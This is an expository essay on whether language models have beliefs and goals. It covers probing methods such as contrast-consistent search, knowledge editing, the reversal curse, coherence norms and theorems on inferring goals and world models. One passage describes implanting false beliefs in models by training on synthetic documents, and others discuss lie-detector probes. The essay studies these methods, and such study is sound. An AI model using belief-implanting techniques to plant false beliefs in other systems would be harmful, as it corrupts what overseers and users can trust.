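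The first two rows give opposite answers to the question but have the same loss. CCS can therefore sort answers into two groups without showing which group is true, and Burns and colleagues scored CCS by whichever labelling was more accurate. They suggest that conjunctions could identify the true group. This could work because exchanging true and false turns "and" into "or". A conjunction is true only if both parts are, but under the exchanged labels it would count as true if either part did.

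Burns and colleagues tried CCS on six models and ten sets of questions, which included classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten sets. Across the other five, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers, adjusted so that both options came up equally often, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained on the correct answers. They also tried to mislead the models by beginning the prompt with several wrongly answered questions. For one model, UnifiedQA, this lowered the accuracy of its answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. We would expect this if the model still represented the right answers while giving wrong ones.

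### Consistent features that are not beliefs

However, consistency under negation barely constrains what a probe detects. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss. For example, suppose *p*⁺ is 1 and *p*⁻ is 0 for every question with an even number of letters, and the reverse for every other question. Both terms of the loss are then zero, although the probe's output is unrelated to whether cats are mammals.

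For 1,000 questions, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings (about 10³⁰¹) have zero loss. Adding conjunctions would expose a probe that had swapped true and false throughout. But if the questions are independent, adding conjunctions would not rule out any labelling of the original questions, because each labelling describes a possible world.

The theorem shows that such probes are possible, but not that training will produce them. A probe has to read its labels off the activations, and a simple probe probably couldn't find most of these labellings there. Farquhar and colleagues therefore introduced a feature that a simple probe could find. They gave film reviews to DeepMind's model Chinchilla, adding the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS's accuracy in classifying the reviews fell to chance, 50 per cent, and many of the probes distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

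In a more realistic experiment, the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her opinion of each review. The researchers had chosen these opinions at random, and the probes predicted them instead of whether the review was positive. In another experiment, the researchers described Alice's general outlook without stating her opinion of each text. On the texts where her outlook made a difference, nearly half the probes learned to predict what she would think.

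Two simpler methods with no term for consistency were distracted in much the same way. One looks for the largest differences in the activations, and the other looks for the clearest clusters. This suggests that consistency contributed little even to CCS's successes. The probes may have worked because the right answer was the most prominent feature left in the activations after the researchers removed the difference between "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies this prominence as an unstated assumption of the original method.

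Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that the assumption failed even without distractor words such as "banana". They applied CCS to Meta's model LLaMA 30b, using simple statements and their negations. The probes achieved low losses, but their accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent, and 50 is the lowest possible score when researchers choose the better of two labellings. The probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not". In the model's last layer, its average output was 0.968 for statements without the word and 0.035 for statements with it.

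These failures are poor evidence that the models lacked beliefs. In the banana experiment, the probes picked up the difference between the two words, but the activations also separated positive reviews from negative ones, less prominently.

### Probes that fail on "not"

Researchers can avoid some of this trouble by training a probe on statements they know to be true or false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell did this with some success, and Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt those probes for LLaMA 30b. After training on statements about topics such as animals, cities and inventions, the rebuilt probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of statements about scientific facts, depending on the layer.

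When Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on negations of such statements, accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent. They then trained new probes on the positive versions of the test statements and on 550 negated statements about companies. Even these probes classified only 53 to 60 per cent of the negated test statements correctly.

A probe that ignored the word "not" would be wrong about a negation whenever it was right about the original statement, so it would score about 18 per cent on the negations. A probe that detected truth would still score near 82 per cent. The actual scores fell between these two, which suggests that the probes were responding to something that negation affects but does not reliably reverse.

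Herrmann and Levinstein say that failures of this kind led computer scientists to look for representations that remain coherent when statements are negated or combined. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that probes generalised better after training on statements together with their opposites. Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation in *Truth is Universal* (2024), where they found two directions in models' activations that are relevant to truth. True statements score high along the first direction whether or not they contain "not", while along the second they score high if affirmative and low if negative.

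Suppose each direction gives every statement a score of +1 or −1. The two directions give the same scores to affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those might add the two scores. It then gives 2 to true affirmative statements and −2 to false ones, but 0 to every negative statement. If it gives somewhat more weight to the second direction, it will label true negative statements false and false ones true, as most of Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did. On this account, the models did represent whether negative statements were true, but a probe could not learn how from affirmative statements alone.

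Later work suggests that this depends on the model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao et al., 2025) reports that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models have stronger ones, particularly when the test involves negation.

To find out which of these explanations fits a particular model, we could start by asking it the negated questions. If it answers them correctly but the probe fails, the probe is probably at fault. If the model endorses both "the earth orbits the sun" and "the earth doesn't orbit the sun", we should doubt that it has the belief. If its beliefs are fragmented, we might find that one direction works for affirmative statements and another for negative ones, and that changes along each direction affect only the model's answers to that kind of statement.

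Even an accurate probe may not measure what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by consulting an uncle who is always wrong and predicting the opposite of what he says. The forecasts are excellent and depend entirely on the uncle's views, but they contradict those views, which he still follows when he buys shares. A probe trained to match the truth could likewise use a model's beliefs to produce accurate outputs that don't match those beliefs.

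### Editing one fact

A model that believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris should also hold beliefs that follow from this, such as that a visitor to the tower needs to travel to France. Researchers can test this by changing the first belief and checking whether the others change too. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed weights in the language model GPT-J so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also produced text advising people who wanted to see the tower to go to Rome. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of models' honesty, cites later work by Meng and colleagues as evidence that a model uses an encoded fact consistently across prompts. But other researchers found such edits fragile. For example, when given the words "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

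An edit could also appear to have the right consequences because it changed the model's answers indiscriminately. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase et al., 2021) tested whether models' beliefs were consistent under entailment and, as a control, used pairs of logically unrelated facts to check that models treated them as independent. If an edit about the Eiffel Tower also changes the model's answer about the boiling point of lead, the edit's effects on its travel advice are weaker evidence of inference.

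In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues published RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 factual edits that tests whether a model also updates the facts that follow from each edit. They found that the editing methods of the time failed to change the models' knowledge consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. This suggests that the models could draw many of the inferences, but the edits had not put the new fact where it would be available for them.

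Deciding which consequences should follow from an edit is hard. An edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't settle whether workers moved it there or Gustave Eiffel built it there, or whether it was part of the Paris exhibition of 1889. Hofweber and colleagues point out that an edit is not a response to evidence, so we cannot judge it as we would judge a person's response to learning something new. They argue that any norms of coherence that applied to the model before the edit still apply afterward. If so, we can require the edited model's answers to fit together, but we should allow either account of how the tower came to be in Rome.

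Suppose a model gives consistent answers about the Eiffel Tower's city, its country and how to get there. After an edit, it gives Rome as the city but France as the country. The edit has probably either produced a fragmented belief or only changed which word follows a certain phrase. This inconsistency does not show that the original belief was fragmented. To find that out, researchers would need to test all the answers before the edit, then change whatever state seems to support them and see whether the answers change together.

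In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues compared several ways of implanting false beliefs in language models. They edited particular weights, stated a false claim in the prompt, or trained the model on synthetic documents that took the claim for granted. They then tested whether the model applied the claim in indirectly related situations, whether it stood by the claim when challenged, and whether it represented the claim internally much as it represented facts learned in the ordinary way. Training on documents often produced a belief that behaved like genuine knowledge, but editing and prompting did not.

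Even the documents worked less well for facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world. These implanted beliefs were brittle, and their internal representations differed from those of genuine knowledge. This could mean that the method produces shallow beliefs, but we might also expect the same result if the model's other beliefs are well connected. Someone who has learned a lot of physics should be hard to persuade that gravity pushes things upward, because the claim conflicts with so much else they believe. Researchers could test the second explanation by weakening some of the model's other beliefs and checking whether the implanted belief becomes more stable.

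### The reversal curse

A model can also fail to draw a consequence from a fact that nobody has edited. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly answered questions such as "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 per cent of the time. They also trained models on invented facts that each described a named person. Given only the description, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

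This seems to violate one of the simplest implications, that if Mary is Tom's mother, then Tom is Mary's son. But models could reverse such a statement when it appeared in the prompt, so they could draw the inference. Their difficulty was with facts they had to recall from their weights.

People also recall some facts more easily in one direction. Someone may know what a foreign word means but be unable to produce the word, and we would not conclude that she lacks a belief about its meaning. We could test a model similarly by giving it both names and asking whether the second person is the first person's child. If it answers correctly but cannot produce the name, it may have the belief and have trouble retrieving it. If it can do neither, the weights may store something closer to a rule for continuing sentences about Tom Cruise, which would resemble the lookup table that needed a separate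 row for every sentence.

GPT-4's scores are not evidence about current models, and a current model could answer correctly without storing the fact in both directions. If it reasons before answering, it could run through famous people whose parents it can name until it finds a match. An interpreter would have to prevent this search to learn what the weights contain, but not to learn what the whole system can work out.

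### Consistency in answers

Chatbots' answers are the easiest thing to test, and in older models they varied a good deal with wording. The accuracy of the adjusted answers that Burns and colleagues collected had an average standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points across different prompts for the same task, compared with 3.2 for CCS. If a model's answer changes when we rephrase the question, that is some evidence that the answer depended on the words and not on a belief about what they express.

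In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested whether models accepted the consequences of their answers. They asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings. A model that said yes to the first two questions counted as coherent if it also said yes to the third, and incoherent if it said no. They excluded cases where the model did not accept both premises. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral showed no clear overall trend, though larger models sometimes did better than smaller ones in the same family.

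A model that said yes to everything would get a perfect score on this measure, because it would accept every conclusion along with every premise. Coherence scores are therefore informative only if the model is also tested on questions whose correct answer is no. *The MASK Benchmark* reports that larger models passed belief-consistency checks more often, so the low scores of small, older models are a poor guide to how the best current models would score.

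*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about recent models. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, on three kinds of question, with 500 cases of each: whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. They used sixteen prompts for each case. In three they asked how likely something was, and in thirteen they asked for a decision.

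Some of the decisions were equivalent because they called for acting at the same probabilities. One prompt might give the rule directly, which was to act if the probability was above one third. Another might specify that failing to act when action was needed was twice as bad as acting needlessly. A third might offer a bet that gained two points if the event occurred and lost one point if it didn't. A model whose goal is to get as many points as possible, and which gives the event a probability of 0.6, should accept the bet because its expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. At a probability of 0.2 it should decline, because its expected loss is 0.4 points.

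Smolin and Wilder inferred a single number from some of the model's answers about a case, interpreted it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the model's other answers about the case. They recognised that this would be worthless without restrictions, because a single real number can encode any pattern of answers if we can choose freely how to decode it. They therefore required that the higher the number, the more likely the model was to act as if the event were true.

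For the strongest models, the inferred number put pairs of cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using two numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. The method also worked on forms of decision and subjects that the researchers had not used to fit it. For the best models, just asking for a probability provided over 90 per cent of the predictive benefit of using all the other answers.

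Weaker models were less predictable, and their decisions depended more on how the problem was described. They often required a higher probability before acting if the prompt described the action as a bet. Suppose such a model gives an event a probability of 60 per cent but declines a bet that is worth taking at anything above 33 per cent. If it reliably accepts such bets once it gives a probability above 80 per cent, it may have a stable belief and be cautious about betting, rather than have contradictory beliefs. Smolin and Wilder mention risk aversion as one possible reason. We could test this by varying the stakes while holding the evidence fixed. If the model is cautious, the odds it accepts should change in a regular way, but the probability it reports should not change.

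Smolin and Wilder's study tests implication only in part. It shows that many answers about one event are related as they would be if they came from someone with a degree of belief. It does not test whether the model's probabilities for an event and its negation add up to one, or whether the model respects entailments between different events. A model could do very well on these tests and still assign a 60 per cent probability to a patient having kidney disease and a 60 per cent probability to the patient not having it.

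### Reasoning and the separate runs of a model

Current models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the same model can reason differently each time. To measure how much this matters, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 generate several passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each domain, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each passage. Typically about half the variation in the probabilities for a given case depended on which passage preceded the answer. Answers that followed the same passage also usually predicted the models' decisions better than answers that followed different ones.

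Whether contradictory answers show contradictory beliefs depends on what we ascribe the beliefs to. Suppose a model says in one conversation that a player is the werewolf and in another that she isn't. If we ascribe beliefs to the weights, they seem to hold a contradiction, but if we ascribe beliefs to each run, two runs disagree, as two doctors with the same training might disagree about a patient. Lewis's pocket calculator raised a similar problem, since we had to decide which kind of thing to interpret before we could interpret any one of them.

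We can test whether a contradiction survives within a single run by having the model reason once about the werewolf, copying the conversation, and asking one copy whether the player is the werewolf and the other whether she isn't. If both copies usually say yes, differences in reasoning don't explain the contradiction. If the contradiction disappears when we put both questions to one copy, the model may be able to combine information that it normally uses separately, which would be evidence of fragmentation. If the model still says yes to both, we should doubt that its answers express a belief about the player.

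### Whether models ought to be coherent

Hofweber and colleagues hold that norms of coherence don't apply to models trained only to predict text, and they also doubt that such models have beliefs. They argue that truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs but not for every state that represents the world. For example, if I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my imagining isn't incorrect just because I'm not one.

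In their view, the states of a purely predictive model are judged by how well they help it predict the next word, rather than by their truth. Such a model may build an internal picture of the world because this improves its predictions. But if a false, simpler picture gave better predictions, the model would be working as intended by using it. Its states would therefore not be beliefs, even if they happened to be true. They can become beliefs if developers later reward truthful answers, connect the model to the world through something like a camera, or select training text for its truth.

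James Joyce argued in 1998 that if a system aims at truth, its credences should obey the laws of probability, and Hofweber and colleagues apply this argument to language models. In the argument, inaccuracy is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain and 0.6 that it won't, which add up to 1.3 instead of 1. Its inaccuracy is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45 if it rains, and 0.7² + 0.4² = 0.65 if it doesn't. Lowering each credence by 0.15, to 0.55 and 0.45, reduces the inaccuracy to about 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it doesn't, so the new credences are more accurate in both cases. Joyce showed that such an improvement is always possible for credences that violate the laws of probability, but not for those that obey them.

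The argument gives a model that aims at accuracy a reason to avoid incoherence, but that reason is sometimes not very strong. In the example, coherence reduces inaccuracy by only 0.045, while learning to read a weather forecast might reduce it by far more. A model trained for truthfulness could do better by tolerating some contradictions if making every belief coherent used up computation it needed for learning facts.

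Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty. Human raters reward answers they believe to be true, and these may be false. One could reply that our own senses only tell us how things seem, and we still count as having beliefs. But raters may also reward an answer for being polite or for agreeing with them. A model's internal states could then result from several standards at once, and it is unclear how much weight truth needs among them before the states are required to be coherent.

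An analogy with evolution challenges the first step of the argument. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that natural selection favoured people for reproducing, yet people track the truth in some domains because it helps them reproduce. They use this to answer critics who say a system trained to predict words cannot also track truth. Hofweber and colleagues could accept that such a system tracks truth and still deny that truth is its standard of correctness. But the same reasoning seems to cast doubt on whether truth is the standard for human beliefs, such as the biologically useful belief that one will not be hurt in a fight. If we call that belief a mistake whenever it is false, we need some reason to treat a language model's false but useful representation differently.

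Even when the norm applies, it is hard to test whether it has any influence. A fine-tuned model that contradicts itself might be violating a norm of truthfulness, or it might still be matching contradictory text from its earlier training. Hofweber and colleagues propose separating these explanations by training models from scratch on partly artificial text whose incoherence researchers can measure. They report from related work that a model's internal probabilities appeared to track how incoherent its training text was, and that the model revised its beliefs far less well than an ideal reasoner would. They think the first result largely supports the view that rational norms are effective. Yet if the model was trained only to predict text, their own argument implies that no norm of coherence applied to it, and we would expect a model that had learned the text well to match the text's incoherence.

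## Ascribing goals

We have to infer what a system wants mainly from what it does. One principle is that a system wants *p*, where *p* is the goal's satisfaction condition, if it tends to do what would bring *p* about if its beliefs were true. The principle has to mention beliefs because people act on false ones. If Bob opens a tin because he thinks it contains biscuits, he wants a biscuit even if the tin turns out to be empty.

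In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett takes a version of this principle as the starting point for everyday psychology and uses it to reject an example of Ned Block's. Block's vending machine sells a Coke for a dime, but if someone puts in a nickel, it enters a second state in which it sells a Coke for one more nickel. Block called the second state a low-level analogue of wanting a nickel. Bennett objects that in that state the machine does nothing that it "thinks" will bring it a nickel. The principle therefore rules out ascribing this desire to the machine, but by itself it rules out few other ascriptions.

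### A reward for every policy

Computer scientists often represent goals with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. A policy is a rule that determines which action a system takes in each situation, and it is optimal for a reward function if no other policy collects more reward. Every policy is optimal for some reward function, because we can define one that gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes in each situation and 0 to all other actions. The policy then collects the highest possible reward at every step. For example, a network that plays Othello badly is optimal for a reward function that rewards exactly the moves it makes.

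In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and biases. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces that policy.

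Suppose a mouse always goes towards cheese. All of these accounts fit its behaviour perfectly:

| What the mouse's reward function favours | What its planner does |
| --- | --- |
| Getting cheese | Chooses the action with the highest reward |
| Avoiding cheese | Chooses the action with the lowest reward |
| Nothing, since every action gets 0 | Goes towards cheese whatever the reward |
| Each step that the mouse in fact takes | Chooses the action with the highest reward |

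Watching the mouse for longer will not show which of the four accounts is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and all four accounts still fit its behavior. Some other ambiguities about rewards do disappear if we observe an optimal agent in enough different environments, and some are harmless, such as whether we measure reward in ones or in tens.

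### Why simplicity does not help

A preference for simple explanations would not reliably select the first account of the mouse, although that account looks simpler than its rivals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any account that fits an agent lets us calculate the agent's policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so the account can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy alone. We can turn a description of the policy into the third or fourth account by adding only a few lines of code, so those two are always about as short as any account can be. The second account is at most slightly longer than the first, because reversing the first account's reward and planner takes little more than two minus signs.

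For people, the correct account is probably longer than these degenerate ones, because it has to separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. In one experiment, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of a shopper would have to include how much of each offer came from this bias, while her policy includes only what she would offer. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that this part of their argument is qualitative, and that the length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the correct account was very short, but they would have to know the correct account first.

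They conclude that we need what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that we cannot learn these assumptions from observing behaviour. The principle linking goals to beliefs is one such assumption. It rules out the second account of the mouse, because a mouse that wanted to avoid cheese and knew where the cheese was would go the other way. An interpreter could restore that account by also reversing the mouse's beliefs, as with the woman and her umbrella, but those beliefs would conflict with what the mouse can see and smell.

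The theorem also concerns an observer who knows only the policy. Researchers with access to a network's weights know more, and might find an internal state that represents the value of cheese and that other parts of the network use.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

The fourth account of the mouse works only because its reward function mentions the mouse's own actions. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) avoid such accounts by letting researchers choose which facts about the world a goal may concern, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. Following Dennett, they hold that we may ascribe a goal to the extent that doing so helps us predict behaviour, and they calculate how much it helps.

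Suppose there is cheese either to the left or to the right of the mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The hypothesis that it wants cheese but is only moderately competent predicts this well, by giving a probability of 0.8 to each move towards the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues score a prediction by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. On average this hypothesis scores

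0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50,

while guessing left or right at random scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. The measure is also 0 for anything the mouse cannot affect, such as tomorrow's weather.

A mouse that always avoided the cheese would score 0.69 too, because the measure shows only that its success or failure was unlikely to be accidental. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could add a minus sign for systematic failure. The measure can also give a higher score to a narrower goal than the one researchers rewarded. In one test, the agent had to cross a small grid without going over a cliff, and the researchers widened the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, because a wider target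 is easier to reach by luck. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, as if it wanted only those.

The goal-directedness score depends heavily on which facts a goal can be about. If we include the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some goal, so MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. If we leave out the facts its real goal is about, the system's score may be misleadingly low. They therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that the system has none.

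### When one mechanism is enough

The third account of the mouse, the remaining rival, is that it has no goals and just follows a rule, as a thermostat does. Bennett holds that when a single mechanical description covers all the cases that a goal covers, we should accept the mechanical description and reject the goal. By this rule, which he calls the unity condition, a system has a goal only if that goal explains some class of its behaviour that no single mechanistic generalisation covers.

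Bennett's best example is a chameleon that catches a fly with its tongue. We naturally say that the chameleon wants to eat the fly and thinks this is how to get it. But suppose we discover that one simple mechanism makes the tongue shoot out whenever a fly is close, in a direction that depends on where the fly is. Bennett expects most of us to say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and give up the claim about what the chameleon wants.

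An animal may get food by running, climbing, digging, swimming or keeping still, in response to many different sights, sounds and smells. In every case, it has evidence that some action will get it food, and takes that action. A physiologist could explain each episode separately and more deeply, but probably wouldn't find anything else that all of them share and the animal's other behaviour lacks. Ascribing the goal of getting food also lets us predict that the animal will go after a rabbit *somehow*, which no list of separate mechanisms would let us predict.

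Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal could lose its goals when somebody discovered the mechanism. Bennett replied that the ascription depends on whether there is a single mechanism, not on whether we know of it. Ascribing a goal is therefore usefully risky, since a discovery about the system's workings could show that the ascription was false all along. Christopher Peacocke objected that an animal might have only one way of catching flies and still want to catch them. Bennett answered that we have little reason to ascribe a goal if the animal makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, and that if it responds to many kinds of clue, it satisfies the condition after all.

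We should not ascribe a goal to a neural network if a simple rule covers just the cases in which the network seems to pursue that goal. The fact that a network does the same arithmetic with the same weights on every input is not such a rule, because it covers everything the network does. Suppose a language model refuses to reveal a password, and someone proposes that it has the goal of keeping the password secret. If it refuses whenever, and only when, the word "password" appears in a request, we don't need the goal to explain its refusals. If it also refuses requests in other languages, requests for one letter at a time and requests for a poem whose initials spell the password, the goal accounts for refusals of requests that have no wording in common.

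The condition can also help us choose between two goals. A monkey might give a warning cry to make other monkeys climb trees, or to make them believe that a leopard is nearby. If monkeys also give the cry when all the others are already in trees, the first goal doesn't cover every case. Bennett recommends ascribing the more sophisticated goal only if the simpler one fails in this way.

### Means, obstacles and new beliefs

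Having one goal roughly implies having certain others. If a system wants an end and believes that some means would make it more likely, it should also want the means, unless the drawbacks are too great. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on language models with twenty short scenarios. Each scenario had two starting situations, and each start could lead to either of two endings with some probability. If the good ending is worth 10 and the other is worth 0, a start with a 70 per cent chance of leading to the good ending should be worth 7, and one with a 20 per cent chance should be worth 2.

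The researchers used each model's choices between the four situations to estimate how much it valued each one, then checked whether the values of the starts followed from those of the endings. The fit was much better for larger models. It disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, so not just any set of numbers would have produced it.

Means-end reasoning also makes it harder to identify a system's ultimate goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards the step as towards the outcome. For example, if a robot can repair a machine only with a certain key, its goal may appear to be getting the key just as much as repairing the machine. To tell the difference, we could give the robot another way to repair the machine and see whether it still goes for the key.

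Obstacles provide a similar test. Clarke points out in *Goal Ascription for the A-rational* that when Bob takes a biscuit from a tin, his movements and surroundings don't settle whether he meant to take a biscuit, meant to take whatever was in the tin, or did it by accident. If we lock the tin and put some biscuits on a shelf, Bob will go to the shelf if he wants a biscuit, or look for the key if he wants the contents of the tin. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra think infants infer goals this way, by assuming that an action is a reasonable way to reach its goal given the physical obstacles. They think infants can do this without ascribing any beliefs.

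But persistence is not enough for a goal. A dammed river also reaches the sea by another route, although Bennett's condition excludes it because one generalisation about water flowing downhill covers every case. The river also differs from Bob because we cannot mislead it. If we tell Bob, falsely, that the biscuits are now in the shed, he will go to the shed. His goal combines with a belief he has just acquired to produce a journey he may never have made before.

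We can also test for systematicity in goals. Suppose a delivery robot serves ten addresses, and any one of ten roads may be closed. This gives 100 combinations of address and closed road, each of which may require a different route. If we train the robot on half the combinations and it chooses sensible routes for the rest, we have evidence that it combines separate goals and beliefs rather than relying on a lookup table. The test also limits how freely an interpreter can exchange beliefs for desires. If we explain a strange route to one address by the robot's belief that a certain road is closed, the same belief must explain its routes to the other nine.

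### One set of beliefs for many goals

When a system is competent at enough different goals, we can calculate a world model from its choices, meaning an estimate of the probability that each action in each situation will lead to each possible next situation. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves this for agents that receive a goal as an instruction and choose actions to achieve it.

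Their method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. Suppose we want to know the probability that a sticky door will open when the agent pushes it. We instruct the agent to push the door 100 times and have it open either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. The agent must commit to one of these results at the start. If it chooses "more than *k*" for every *k* up to 69 and "at most *k*" from 70 onwards, its choices imply a probability of about 0.7.

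Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem includes a failure rate δ. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 achieves each goal at least half as often as the best possible agent would. If *P* is the true probability and *n* is the greatest number of steps in the goals, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a true probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 with goals of 101 steps and at most 0.01 with goals of 10,001 steps. So an agent that can pursue very long goals must have learned a good deal about its environment, even if it often fails. This conclusion does not apply to agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

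They tested a simplified version of the method in an artificial environment with 20 situations and five possible actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered probabilities were still accurate on average and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), judging by its title, extends the result to environments that the agent can observe only in part.

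The theorem recovers facts about the environment, which may not be what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues add that if we instead assume an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own world model, the same method recovers that model, whether or not it is true. Any two of the agent's beliefs, goals and behaviour then determine the third, at least approximately, so we can try to infer its goals from its beliefs and behaviour, or infer its beliefs from its goals and behaviour. We know the goals here because we gave the instructions and assumed that the agent follows them, but we don't know the goals of a system that may have its own.

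The theorem also does not specify how the agent stores its knowledge. A huge table listing the right action for every instruction would satisfy it, because the probabilities could be recovered from the table. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that the term "world model" has become ambiguous, and that on some uses any policy for choosing actions implicitly contains a world model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown that an agent uses its world model to plan.

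### Preferences that imply other preferences

Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. Decision theorists have worked out complete sets of such requirements, which do for preferences what the rules about negation and conjunction do for beliefs. The best known is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s considered preferences among lotteries, where a lottery gives each outcome a known probability. They had four main axioms:

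- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the system prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it ranks A above B and B above C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery between A and C to one between B and C with the same probabilities.

If a system satisfies these axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the system always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These numbers are unique up to positive affine transformation, so we can multiply them all by the same positive number and add the same constant to each, but can't change them in any other way. Suppose a system is indifferent between a certain draw at Othello and a 60 per cent chance of winning with a 40 per cent chance of losing. If we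 set the utility of a loss at 0 and that of a win at 1, the utility of a draw must be 0.6. If we use 40 and 100 instead, it must be 76. A draw is six tenths of the way from a loss to a win on every such scale, but the ratio of a win's utility to a draw's changes with the scale, so it makes no sense to ask whether a win is twice as good as a draw.

This is a strong constraint, because the utilities of three outcomes determine the system's preferences among infinitely many lotteries. But it assumes that the system believes the probabilities we state. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory does not require this, and has the system rank propositions, which are also the things it has beliefs about. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

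In Jeffrey's theory, even a complete and coherent preference ranking usually doesn't determine a system's probabilities, because changes in desirability can compensate for changes in probability. Suppose a system gives itself a 0.5 probability of winning a game, and winning has a desirability of 1 and losing −1. We get the same ranking with a 0.75 probability of winning and desirabilities of ⅔ and −2. Either way, playing without knowing the result has a desirability of 0, which is below winning and above losing. In general, if a proposition that is certain to be true has a desirability of 0, we can multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + *c* × (its desirability) and divide its desirability by the same factor without changing the ranking. This works for any number *c* that keeps all the factors positive (here *c* is 0.5). The ranking fixes the probabilities only if desirabilities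 have no upper or lower limit.

Richens and colleagues raise a different objection, that theorems of this type may fit beliefs and utilities to a system that has learned nothing. For example, a system that acts at random behaves just as it might if it were indifferent among all outcomes.

Describing outcomes more finely can also make any pattern of choices coherent. The philosopher John Broome imagined a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. If staying at home counts as a single outcome, these preferences form a cycle and violate transitivity. But Maurice explains that he would feel like a coward if he turned down mountaineering to stay at home, and wouldn't if he had only turned down Rome. He therefore treats staying at home as a different outcome in each case, and his preferences no longer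 form a cycle.

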